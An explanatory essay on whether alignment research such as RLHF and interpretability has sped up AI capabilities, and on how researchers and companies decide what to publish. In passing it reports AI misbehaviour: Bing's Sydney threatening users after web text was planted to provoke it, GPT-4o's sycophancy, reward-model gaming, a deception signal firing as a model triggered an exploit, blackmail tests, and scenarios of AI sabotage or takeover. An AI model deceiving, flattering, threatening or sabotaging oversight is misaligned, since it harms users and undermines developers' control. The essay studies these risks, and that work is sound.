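Some alignment research has made AI more useful and profitable. The most disputed example is RLHF, the method of training on human ratings. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed it, the company used it to build ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success brought heavy investment into AI. The people involved still disagree about how much of this they caused and whether they should regret it.

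### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model only continues text. If someone asks it to explain the moon landing to a child, it may produce a list of similar requests instead of an explanation, because web pages that contain one such request often contain several. This can happen even if the model contains a lot of information about the moon landing.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors for the three-step process.

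1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Researchers call this *supervised fine-tuning*.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

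The reward model learns scores that predict the contractors' choices. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

In the third step, a model that chases the score too hard may find answers that fool the reward model. The team therefore subtracted a penalty when the model strayed from what it had learned in the first step. For an answer with score *r*, the model earned

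*r* − *β* × log(*p*/*p*₀)

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives that answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave after the first step, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 2.3*β* points.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano had been writing since 2015 about training AI on people's judgements of its actions. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered starting with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. In their paper that year, they used this feedback to train simple simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Christiano wanted to move on to language models, which he thought mattered most for alignment, but an early prototype was too weak to be worth scaling up.

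Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI the same year and led a team that completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team trained models to summarise text. Some team members then began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that the project's leader, John Schulman, presented it as alignment research because a model that can look things up should be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A team member later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", since WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training.

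Something similar happened at the other two leading companies. At DeepMind, Irving led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had thought the method was too easy to work, but later said "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." For its first paper, Anthropic built a general-purpose assistant so that its researchers would have something to align.

Ngo concludes that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI at all three companies, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He had also cited OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with size and data, as proof that Amodei wouldn't hold back even research that plainly sped up AI. He retracted that claim after readers pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months,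 and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it.

### How much better did RLHF make the models?

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. They still chose it 71% of the time when the team gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples.

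Because the model had learned to satisfy these raters' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied no training data. That group preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of individual contractors. But both groups came from the same hiring firms, and people who rate answers for a living may share habits that ordinary customers don't.

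The small model surely didn't contain more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size. RLHF even made the models worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, until the team mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training. RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use. GPT-3 could already answer questions about computer code, for example, but it needed more careful prompting. Christiano argues that RLHF therefore adds little to the abilities that make AI dangerous and speeds up AI mostly by making it more useful. That indirect effect could still be large, because revenue from useful products pays for bigger models.

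He also thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had stopped after supervised training on good conversations. Ngo objected that raters had preferred the tiny InstructGPT model to a giant one with supervised training, but this was a misreading, since the giant model was plain GPT-3. In a better comparison from the same paper, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. That is a solid improvement, but it doesn't show whether the public would have ignored a chatbot without it.

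Microsoft may have run something like that experiment by accident. In early 2023 it released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training without RLHF, and both Ngo and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, took Sydney as a sign that RLHF mattered. But Microsoft may have just trained it badly, and Sydney also searched the web, where users were planting text to provoke it. Nobody outside the company knew how it had trained the model, so the case is suggestive at best.

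### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano believes that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, because it becomes more valuable as models improve. He says Schulman would have done it anyway, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka found this example unconvincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued that RLHF would speed up AI. He wanted to see an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's circle, but Anthropic's team came largely from OpenAI and DeepMind's chatbot came from Irving.

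Some independent evidence supports Christiano's view. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing between 2016 and 2020. Two other projects, FLAN and T0, taught language models to follow instructions without RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN and T0 data by nearly four to one. This was partly because those projects used tasks that a computer can grade easily, such as classification, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

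So the ingredients were available, but only a small group of people who knew each other had combined them. Others would probably have combined them too within a few years, if only because companies wanted chatbots they could sell. AGI wouldn't have been delayed that long, since other work on bigger models would have continued in the meantime.

### Days, weeks or months

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not one of the top ten. He thinks it may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

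Habryka gave a figure that sounds far larger. He compared the effect of ChatGPT to an extra $10 billion or so of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable, but Habryka was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, including internal spending at companies such as Google. Christiano said he would probably agree with the figure on that scale, where it is an increase of 2–5%.

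They then considered how much sooner AGI would arrive because of the money. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and because ChatGPT might have started a race between Google and Microsoft. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's estimate for RLHF alone is 4 to 8 weeks.

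They made these guesses in early 2023, before most of the boom. Ngo quotes a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT started the boom, that makes a delay of a few weeks look rather small. But investors were also responding to each better model that followed, and they might have noticed GPT-4 a few months later even without ChatGPT. Nobody has a good way to separate these effects. Ngo distrusts the low estimate because Christiano's original defence of RLHF, written soon after ChatGPT came out, didn't mention ChatGPT.

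### What was the safety worth?

RLHF did make the models better behaved. When they had to work from a text the user supplied, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, but they did not improve significantly on tests of bias.

Christiano saw RLHF as the first step towards supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided, for instance by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Such methods also train a model on judgements that are expensive to collect, so they need the same machinery. But he concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't work well with models the size of GPT-3. He had expected it to succeed with models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. Alignment researchers could therefore have worked on something that suited small models while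 they waited for somebody else to build RLHF. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

If RLHF would have come anyway, both the safety it brought and the speed-up were temporary, and the main remaining justification for the work is that it allowed an earlier start on the next step. Ngo thinks this step hardly happened, and that companies instead handed more and more of the supervision to AI models, starting with Constitutional AI.

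The most substantial reply to *What just happened?* came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. He agreed that many of Ngo's examples of alignment research speeding up AI seemed right. He said that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and that if those choices had made things worse, he ought to rethink his own career. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero without examining them.

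Marks gave examples of how things could be worse. Today's AIs could do much more damage than they do, but they mostly refrain. Many write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks with no checkable answer, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. He also gave a scientific reason for starting with RLHF. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether ordinary human ratings would have worked just as well.

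Marks works for a company that profits from this research, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him, and the first two examples are easy to confirm. It is harder to know how much credit alignment research deserves for them. Marks himself thinks all three owe a lot to developers building AI out of language models. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than he expected, but attributes most of that to luck. Another reader objected that without alignment methods, companies couldn't have released such powerful models and would have had to move more slowly.

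Ngo did soften his view of RLHF in one respect. Christiano's team had measured, in their paper on summaries, how the results got worse when a model was trained too hard to maximize the reward model's score. A reader showed Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is rarely pleased with work at AI companies, had praised the team for expecting this failure and measuring it. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

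### Has interpretability made models more powerful?

Engineers who know why a model is good at something may be able to build a better one, so interpretability research could also advance capabilities. The best-known example began with Anthropic's discovery of *induction heads*, which its researchers described in 2022. These are parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a story has mentioned Captain Okafor once, an induction head can predict "Okafor" the next time the word "Captain" appears.

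Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare every word in a text with every other word. Doubling a text's length quadruples the number of comparisons, so long documents require a lot of computation. In December 2022, the paper *Hungry Hungry Hippos* proposed a design, H3, that replaces most of the attention with a *state space model*, which keeps a running summary of the text. The summary must let the model recall details from much earlier in the text, and H3's designers drew on Anthropic's account of induction heads to work out how attention does this. A later design, Hyena, built on H3, and its designers wrote that the work "would not have been possible" without research that included the study of induction heads.

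*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two designs, predicted that neither would shorten the time to AGI by much or become the leading kind of model. A participant in the discussion knew of other papers that credited interpretability with a capability advance, but of none whose advance had contributed to the best models. The same person warned that this was not very reassuring, because very few ideas of any kind survive in the largest models. One would therefore expect a run of failures even if a rare success could have a very large effect.

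In another discussion, someone who doubted the danger asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. Another participant named Hyena, provided that it delivered what its paper promised. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a longer list, though Potts wrote it to defend the field rather than to warn about it. In 2013, two researchers built a record-breaking image-recognition model with the help of a new way to see what such models respond to. The discovery of induction heads led to two state space models, H3 and BASED. Researchers also improved image models after finding that they benefit from *register tokens*, blank slots for storing intermediate results.

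Potts's strongest example is the method transformers use to keep track of word order. Researchers studied what models had learned, saw the limits of the original method and found better ones, which is part of why today's models can read very long documents. This probably meets the challenge, since long documents matter to nearly everyone who uses a language model. But Potts calls it interpretability "in a broad sense", which would include almost any careful study of a model, and engineers did much of this work simply to improve their models. H3 and BASED are better evidence about alignment research, because they can be traced to a company that studies models' inner workings partly for safety, but they are much less important.

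Potts, who loves interpretability, was less positive about what it had done for safety, and in August 2025 still had no safety success to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree that year, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody looked inside the model to find the cause.

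Interpretability has become more useful since then. A reader of *What just happened?* pointed out that Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a section based on interpretability. In a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers saw an internal signal for concealed or deceptive actions activate just as the model wrote a line that triggered an exploit. Another reader offered to bet $90 against $10 that no technique of this era comes close to tracking deception reliably.

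In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant also worried that findings useful to both alignment and capabilities mostly serve capabilities. They could name only one new alignment method from interpretability, *activation addition*, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to steer its behaviour. Someone else replied that alignment could still gain more. They argued that if capabilities are easy because there are many ways to improve them, one more adds little, whereas finding even one workable way to align an AGI could be a huge help if nobody has one.

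### Safety tests that measure capability

Disputes like this would be easier to settle if researchers could measure how closely safety and capability are correlated. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, compared models' safety scores with their capability scores. To measure capability, it gathered the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination, the capability score, captured about 71% of the variation.

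Next they ranked the models by capability and by their result on each safety test, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test. For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team treated anything below 40% as low.

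| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' choices between two anonymous chatbots | 62.1% |
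| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are the benchmarks closest to what RLHF optimises, and scores on both rise with capability. The results at the low end of the table are in some ways more encouraging for alignment research. More capable chatbots were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so capability research was making that problem worse and somebody had to work on it separately. More capable models also knew more about ethics but didn't behave more ethically in the games.

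The method can't show whether a particular piece of research adds to capability, because it compares finished models that differ in hundreds of ways. For example, the study looked at measures of calibration, or well-judged confidence. Across chatbots, one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, because it also rewards right answers. Another measure, calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. But a researcher who applies a calibration technique to a single model can still use the Brier score to see whether the technique works, since the model's knowledge hardly changes.

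These numbers don't justify the team's conclusion that many methods for scalable oversight are repackaged capability research. QuALITY and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, are hard sets of questions, so better models naturally score higher. Oversight depends on whether a person who can't answer a question can get a truthful answer from a model that can, and a model's score on the questions alone doesn't measure that.

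The study tested chatbots from 2024 or earlier, before developers tested their models for blackmail and sabotage as they do now. When one of its researchers mentioned the study in the 2026 discussion of Ngo's essay, a reader asked for results on models from 2025 and 2026. Newer results would be more informative, particularly for tests of whether a model deceives its developers. The researcher repeated the study's recommendation that anyone who publishes a safety test should also report its correlation with capability. This takes little effort to calculate and would make misleading claims of progress easier to spot.

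### AI that does alignment research

Companies increasingly want AI models to do alignment research. Claude has already trained other models to do better on alignment benchmarks without human help. To do this, a model has to think of an experiment, write the training code and interpret the results. It would need the same skills to make a model better at programming. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard to automate alignment research over the past year, and he expects this to speed up AI development far more than its supporters think. He suggests that if companies had automated alignment research a few years ago, the AI models doing it might well have invented today's much more capable reasoning models.

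Marks's case for going ahead is that each generation of AI should help people make the next one safe. This requires that no generation takes over, and that each is able and willing to help align its successor without sabotaging the work. If the plan has any chance of working, even small improvements in today's models are valuable, because every later generation depends on them. Another reader added that if AIs will eventually do most of the alignment research, making them more capable is less harmful than it looks, because it also makes them better researchers.

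Ngo's main objection is that nobody can tell how close an AI is to being able to take over, so the plan would appear to be working until it failed. One version of the plan is to make models better at conceptual research so that they can help with alignment. A researcher who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI called this a very tenuous story and wished that the people working on it would stop.

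How much automation favours capability research over alignment research may depend on how easily a computer can check the work. A capability researcher can often run an experiment and see whether a score went up, and developers can train a model on thousands of tasks like that. Much alignment work can't be scored this way. Marks gives the example of asking an AI to investigate an incident and write a report that leaves the reader with an accurate idea of what happened. Without special effort, AI will therefore get better at capability research first.

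Scalable oversight partly aims to correct this by finding ways to train models on work that is hard to grade. But Ngo suspects that the same difficulty is about to become the main obstacle to more capable AI. A model that learns to judge which alignment experiments are worth running will probably also be better at choosing capability experiments, so researchers who close the gap may speed up both kinds of research.

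## How should researchers decide what to publish?

A researcher whose finding would help with both alignment and capabilities has to compare the two effects before publishing it. Some people in the field follow a simple rule of publishing anything that helps alignment more, relative to capabilities, than current AI research does on average. Nearly every alignment paper passes, because most AI research, such as work on faster chips, does nothing for alignment.

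### The ratio rule

In the 2022 discussion of Wentworth's essay on obscurity, a reader used a model to show when this rule is correct. In the model, researchers produce units of capabilities and units of alignment. AGI arrives when total capabilities reach a threshold, and it is aligned if people have done enough alignment work by then. Suppose AGI is still *K* units of capabilities away, and the world produces *r* units of alignment for each unit of capabilities. The world will then produce *rK* more units of alignment before AGI arrives.

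Now somebody publishes a paper that contributes *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities. The rest of the world has only *K* − *c* units of capabilities left to produce, and while doing so it produces *r*(*K* − *c*) units of alignment. With the paper's own contribution, the total is

*a* + *r*(*K* − *c*) = *rK* + (*a* − *rc*)

The paper changes the final amount of alignment by *a* − *rc*, so it helps if *a*/*c* is greater than *r*.

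For example, suppose *r* is 0.05 and the paper contributes 2 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities. The world would have produced only half a unit of alignment while making those 10 units of capabilities itself, so the paper adds 1.5 units of alignment overall, even though it does five times as much for capabilities.

These numbers and the ones below are invented, but the same arithmetic shows how fame could help or harm. With 1,000 units of capabilities left before AGI, the world would produce 50 units of alignment. If the field's reputation attracts enough researchers to raise *r* to 0.055, that adds 5 units, more than three papers like the one above would add. But suppose someone newly worried about AI founds an AGI company that raises the world's output of capabilities by 10% and does no alignment research. Everyone else produces only about 909 of the remaining 1,000 units of capabilities,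 and so about 45.5 units of alignment, which is about 4.5 fewer than before. If both things happen, the effects cancel exactly, because fame has raised alignment and capabilities output by 10% each.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, by a newcomer, quotes a similar estimate that Paul Christiano made for the whole field. He guessed that between 1% and 10% of AI researchers work on preventing an existential disaster. He thought that if they ignored side effects, they would speed up capabilities about a tenth as much as if they worked on capabilities directly. He also guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. Multiplying the three figures gives a harm equal to between 1% and 10% of the benefit. On those guesses, caution that made safety researchers 20% slower would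 do more harm than it could prevent.

His figures may be less favorable today. Safety papers made up 8.3% of papers at the main conferences in 2026, near the top of his first range. He also expected the harm from speeding up capabilities to grow as the rest of the world did more to prepare for AI. If that harm had doubled, side effects would still cancel only about a sixth of the benefit on average, but a single method such as RLHF could have side effects far above the average.

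### When the rule fails

Wentworth wasn't convinced by the ratio rule. He pointed out that improving the ratio isn't enough to survive, since a field can do so every year and still reach AGI with the alignment problem unsolved. He also didn't know what to picture when comparing a finding's alignment uses with its capability uses.

Adding up units of progress makes sense if they are interchangeable, like bricks in a wall. But a proof missing one essential step may be worthless, and a hundred papers on other subjects won't supply that step.

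The ratio rule also leaves out some kinds of harm. The newcomer who quoted Christiano feared that a method that partly aligned an AI might make extinction less likely but a future full of suffering more likely. A paper on such a method could easily pass the rule.

The result matters only if the outcome is close. If the world is going to produce 50 more units of alignment, an extra 1.5 won't be enough when a safe AGI requires 500, and won't be needed when it requires only 5. The reader who described the model thought that a deep pessimist should therefore ignore the ratio. They might try to delay all AI research in the hope of an unexpected rescue, or publish whatever is most likely to start a worldwide movement to take AI seriously, which would favour making alignment research well known.

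Another participant suggested comparing fractions of the remaining work. If alignment still needs *N* units, a paper passes this stricter test when *a*/*N* is greater than *c*/*K*. If *N* is 100, the example paper does 2% of the remaining alignment work and 1% of the remaining capabilities work, so it passes. If *N* is 300, it does only about 0.7% of the remaining alignment work, so it fails.

If all research passed the stricter test, people would finish alignment before AGI arrived. The ratio rule doesn't guarantee this, because a paper can pass it just by being better than a very bad average. The two tests are equivalent when the world is on course to finish alignment and AGI at the same time, since *r* then equals *N*/*K*. But the stricter test requires an estimate of how much alignment work remains, one of the main things alignment researchers disagree about.

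### Work that can't be hurried

Nate Soares objected in 2022 that some alignment research takes years however many people work on it. In his illustration, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 can be split into five-year projects that run at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year projects, in which each step has to wait for the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year projects, even if that research completes all 900 person-years of the other work.

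The table applies his 26 years to the invented numbers above, assuming that the world produces capabilities at a steady rate.

| What happens | Alignment produced before AGI | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 units | 26 |
| Somebody publishes the example paper | 51.5 units | 25.7 |
| Fame raises *r* to 0.055 | 55 units | 26 |
| A new AGI company raises capabilities output by 10% | 45.5 units | 23.6 |
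| Fame raises *r* and leads to the new company | 50 units | 23.6 |

One paper leaves enough time to finish the 25-year projects, but four papers like it would bring AGI forward by just over a year, too soon for the projects to finish. Fame that also produces a new company is harmless under the ratio rule but a disaster by Soares's reasoning, because AGI would arrive more than a year before anybody could be ready.

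He expects that many researchers could study the thinking of an actual AI in parallel. Finding the right concepts for describing minds is slower because, in his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a generation may have to grow up with a flawed theory before one of its members can replace it. He considers even 25 years optimistic for several rounds of this process.

Soares's readers raised good objections. If capabilities research also has a slow core, only work on that core brings AGI closer, and most papers that mix alignment and capabilities would do little harm. One reader noted that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime, but a defender of Soares replied that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem. Another thought that small changes in timing often matter less than changes in the attitudes of the people who will build AGI. That would favour making alignment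 research respectable even if that left less time before AGI. AI that can do theoretical research might also shorten Soares's 25 years, which are years of human thought, if people can trust its results.

Soares felt more positive about unusual theoretical alignment work than about most research at AI companies, although he thought the unusual work was more likely to bring AGI much closer if it had any effect. A mainstream result makes less difference because someone else will probably have the same idea within months or a few years. He wanted both kinds of researcher to be careful about publishing anything that might speed up AGI, but he didn't conclude that alignment researchers should stop their research.

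### Keeping research private

MIRI went further than most in 2018, when it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results stayed inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, an October 2023 essay criticising such policies, quotes an insider who came to think that "we were overly cautious". The insider said MIRI had feared that if Yudkowsky and Soares discussed their work with other alignment researchers, a way of thinking that also helped with capabilities would spread to OpenAI. The insider thought MIRI hadn't had enough evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

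MIRI has since turned to communicating with the public. It released Yudkowsky's old draft on AGI projects, and he and Soares wrote their book for general readers. An organisation can address the public and still keep its technical findings private, since an engineer can't use a warning that AI might kill everyone to improve a model. But the warning may encourage somebody to start an AI company, so keeping research secret removes only one of the risks of fame.

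The October 2023 essay distinguishes slowing AI by law, which affects everyone, from slowing it by personal restraint, which affects only people who are already worried. Restraint by worried researchers keeps alignment research from the people who build AI. It also weakens the public case for caution, because if everyone who worried about the risk left AI research, politicians would hear that the experts saw no problem.

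A reader who disagreed with the essay said silence seemed clearly right when an idea is so fundamental that nobody can build AGI without discovering it. The researcher can wait until somebody else publishes the idea and then discuss it freely. This reader decides case by case, and called the process "super annoying and stressful". Staying silent about such an idea gives AI developers no help they wouldn't eventually have had, but it also makes other alignment researchers wait. If the idea is the start of one of Soares's 25-year projects, that delay could be a serious loss.

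Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, called on people to stop publishing nearly all ideas and results about AI. Leake argued that even an idea that is already public can get more attention, and that people shouldn't add to it even slightly. Leake admitted that no system existed for sharing such research safely, and suggested keeping it to oneself or thinking about something other than AI. Leake made an exception for research on which goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals, but thought that even some of this could backfire.

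One reader objected to the proposal because the safety field is small. The reader estimated that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would rise by less than 10%. Halving the speed of safety research through secrecy would be a much larger change proportionally. Leake answered that RLHF had helped capabilities far more than the number of people involved would suggest. The reader doubted that example, but the calculation assumes that safety researchers aren't unusually good at finding what makes AI profitable, and the history of ChatGPT gives some reason to question that. Another reader pointed out that support from academics had helped to get AI policies adopted, and that academics won't join a field that publishes nothing.

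Leake later explained that the main aim was to make people consider the effects of publishing instead of publishing out of habit. That is much easier to accept than a general rule against publishing.

### Sharing with a chosen few

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares proposed a compromise between publication and silence, in which interpretability researchers from different organisations would form a network, promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities, and share everything inside it. He didn't think the field needed to close immediately, because he guessed that it was far from any dangerous insight and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to save people from AI, it would first produce serious improvements in capabilities, and that researchers would have to go private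 before then.

Readers suggested what such a network would need, including non-disclosure agreements, a list of trusted people and a forum cut off from the public internet, but nobody had built one. In a related discussion, somebody asked how researchers could keep findings within a trusted circle larger than one organisation. The person who had recommended sharing within a trusted circle admitted that they mostly meant a single research group, because they had no better idea.

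The strongest criticism of the network was that people improve tools by using them. One reader compared interpretability to the free software that engineers use to build neural networks, which got better because thousands of people complained about it, fixed small faults and added features. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if every developer could then easily look inside its models, and did. A closed network might suit a search for one great insight, but it would be a poor way to develop a tool that careless companies also need to use.

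Conjecture wrote rules for its own staff, and the newcomer who quoted Christiano wanted to draft something similar for alignment research in general. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers who considered the question for interpretability in 2023, thought the decision should depend on the type of work. Researchers should first show a few trusted people any work that could greatly advance AI capabilities, and publish widely any work that could advance them only slightly. A post on an alignment forum is an option in between. It is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about alignment, while a paper at a major conference reaches many more people, most of whom don't. Authors can't always control who reads their work, though. A forum post by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, became widely known among academics after his summary of it spread on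 Twitter.

Hobbhahn and Chan consider general insights into how neural networks work the riskiest to publish, because these can lead to new designs or training methods. Ways to detect whether a model has learned a particular concept seem safer, and further examples of a known finding seem safer still. They also advise keeping some tests for deception unpublished, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. They warn researchers not to be too reassured by their own record of harmless publications, because a few findings have most of the effect. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm still knows little about what a major one would do.

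These criteria are more practical than the ratio rule because a researcher can usually tell a general insight from another example of an old one. But Hobbhahn and Chan expect interpretability tools to help capabilities more as they become more useful for safety, so their policy is easiest to follow for the least important results.

Nanda thought the decision about publishing comes too late, because if publishing a finding would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, another researcher consulted, largely agreed, and added that anyone who does such work shouldn't stand to profit from it. Choosing projects this way avoids many hard decisions, but only if researchers can tell before they start what a project is likely to find.

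### Who should make the decision?

When many people can each publish an idea without the others' consent, the least cautious of them decides for everyone. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose ten researchers independently discover something that would be harmful to publish. Each of them judges well and has only a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

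1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If thirty researchers could each publish a dangerous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one publishes is about 96%. The person who publishes will tend to be whoever underestimates the danger most or minds it least. Making the field well known raises this risk, because more people work on the same problems and have the same ideas.

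A researcher can reduce the problem by asking several colleagues and accepting their judgement, even when it seems too cautious. Wentworth noted that the harm is limited when many people have already had an idea, because it probably wouldn't stay secret for long anyway. In that case, publishing the idea only makes it public sooner.

Researchers can also overestimate the danger. The newcomer who discussed Christiano's estimate urged others to consider the worst possible use of their work and to consult someone experienced before publishing. Nanda replied that beginners "wildly overthink the harms of publishing", and that the anxiety drives some of them out of the field. A first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a breakthrough in capabilities. Even the advice to ask an expert can put off a nervous beginner, and Nanda said he would publish fewer posts himself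 if he had to get each one approved.

The newcomer pointed out that publication is irreversible. Nanda answered that this is true of almost any comment on the internet, so irreversibility matters only if the possible harm is also large. The newcomer later withdrew much of the advice and added a note to the post saying that they had been too inexperienced to judge the risk, and that an extreme fear of advancing AI capabilities had held back their own progress.

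Experienced researchers have the opposite temptation, because they can more easily find a respectable argument for what they already want to do. In *What just happened?*, Ngo compares arguments about whether work will help on balance to the plan of an investor who sees a stock market bubble but expects to sell just before it bursts. The plan could work, but it depends on what everyone else does, and people who try it make the bubble bigger. He suggests that researchers choose as if they were deciding for many people in their position, and announce in advance what would change their minds.

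Ngo credits MIRI for its secrecy. He also praises Janus, an independent researcher who knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became popular and, as Ngo understands it, avoided publicising it for fear of speeding up AI. He says the outsiders with the fewest resources have made these sacrifices. This may be because they had less to lose, but a company must also persuade its investors and employees before it can keep quiet about a profitable idea.

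The best policy for most researchers is probably close to Hobbhahn and Chan's, with one change. A researcher who has a general insight that might make AI much more powerful shouldn't be the only judge of whether to publish it. A few colleagues with no stake in the paper could decide, and set a date to reconsider. Researchers can publish everything else as usual, since the benefits of having other people correct their work are fairly certain and the harm from an average paper is very small.

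### What companies keep to themselves

Companies now do much of the most relevant safety research, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private. *On closed door AI safety research* (2025) collects accounts from current and former employees. Its author thinks ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, explain most unpublished safety work, but suspects that companies also hold some back to protect their reputation or their lead over competitors.

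According to that post, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. A former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that much of the safety work there remained unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval had become harder to get over the years, particularly for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution.

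That last restriction matters for the public's view of AI risk. A paper about a problem nobody can solve is the kind that might persuade a government to act, but it also embarrasses the company.

Employees of Anthropic described a more open policy. One said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when this hurt its business, though it didn't publish everything. Another later said that researchers were generally free to publish but weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of preparing it. An outside critic had the impression that Anthropic was holding back research on scalable oversight and on preventing misuse, although its president, Daniela Amodei, had said "we publish our safety research". Openness can also bring bad press. One reader of the 2025 post recalled that newspapers attacked Claude after Anthropic reported its blackmail experiments, while other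 companies published nothing similar.

Commercial secrecy and secrecy for safety tend to cover different findings. A cautious researcher would withhold a finding that makes AI more powerful and publish one that only makes it safer. A company gains from withholding either kind if customers will pay for the improvement. Another reader of the post argued that customers will pay for a model that reliably does its job, but not for one that is slightly less likely to end the world, because everyone shares that benefit whichever company they buy from. If so, companies have the strongest reason to keep secret the methods that make models dependable today. They have less reason to hide methods that help only against a future catastrophe, but also less reason to fund that research.

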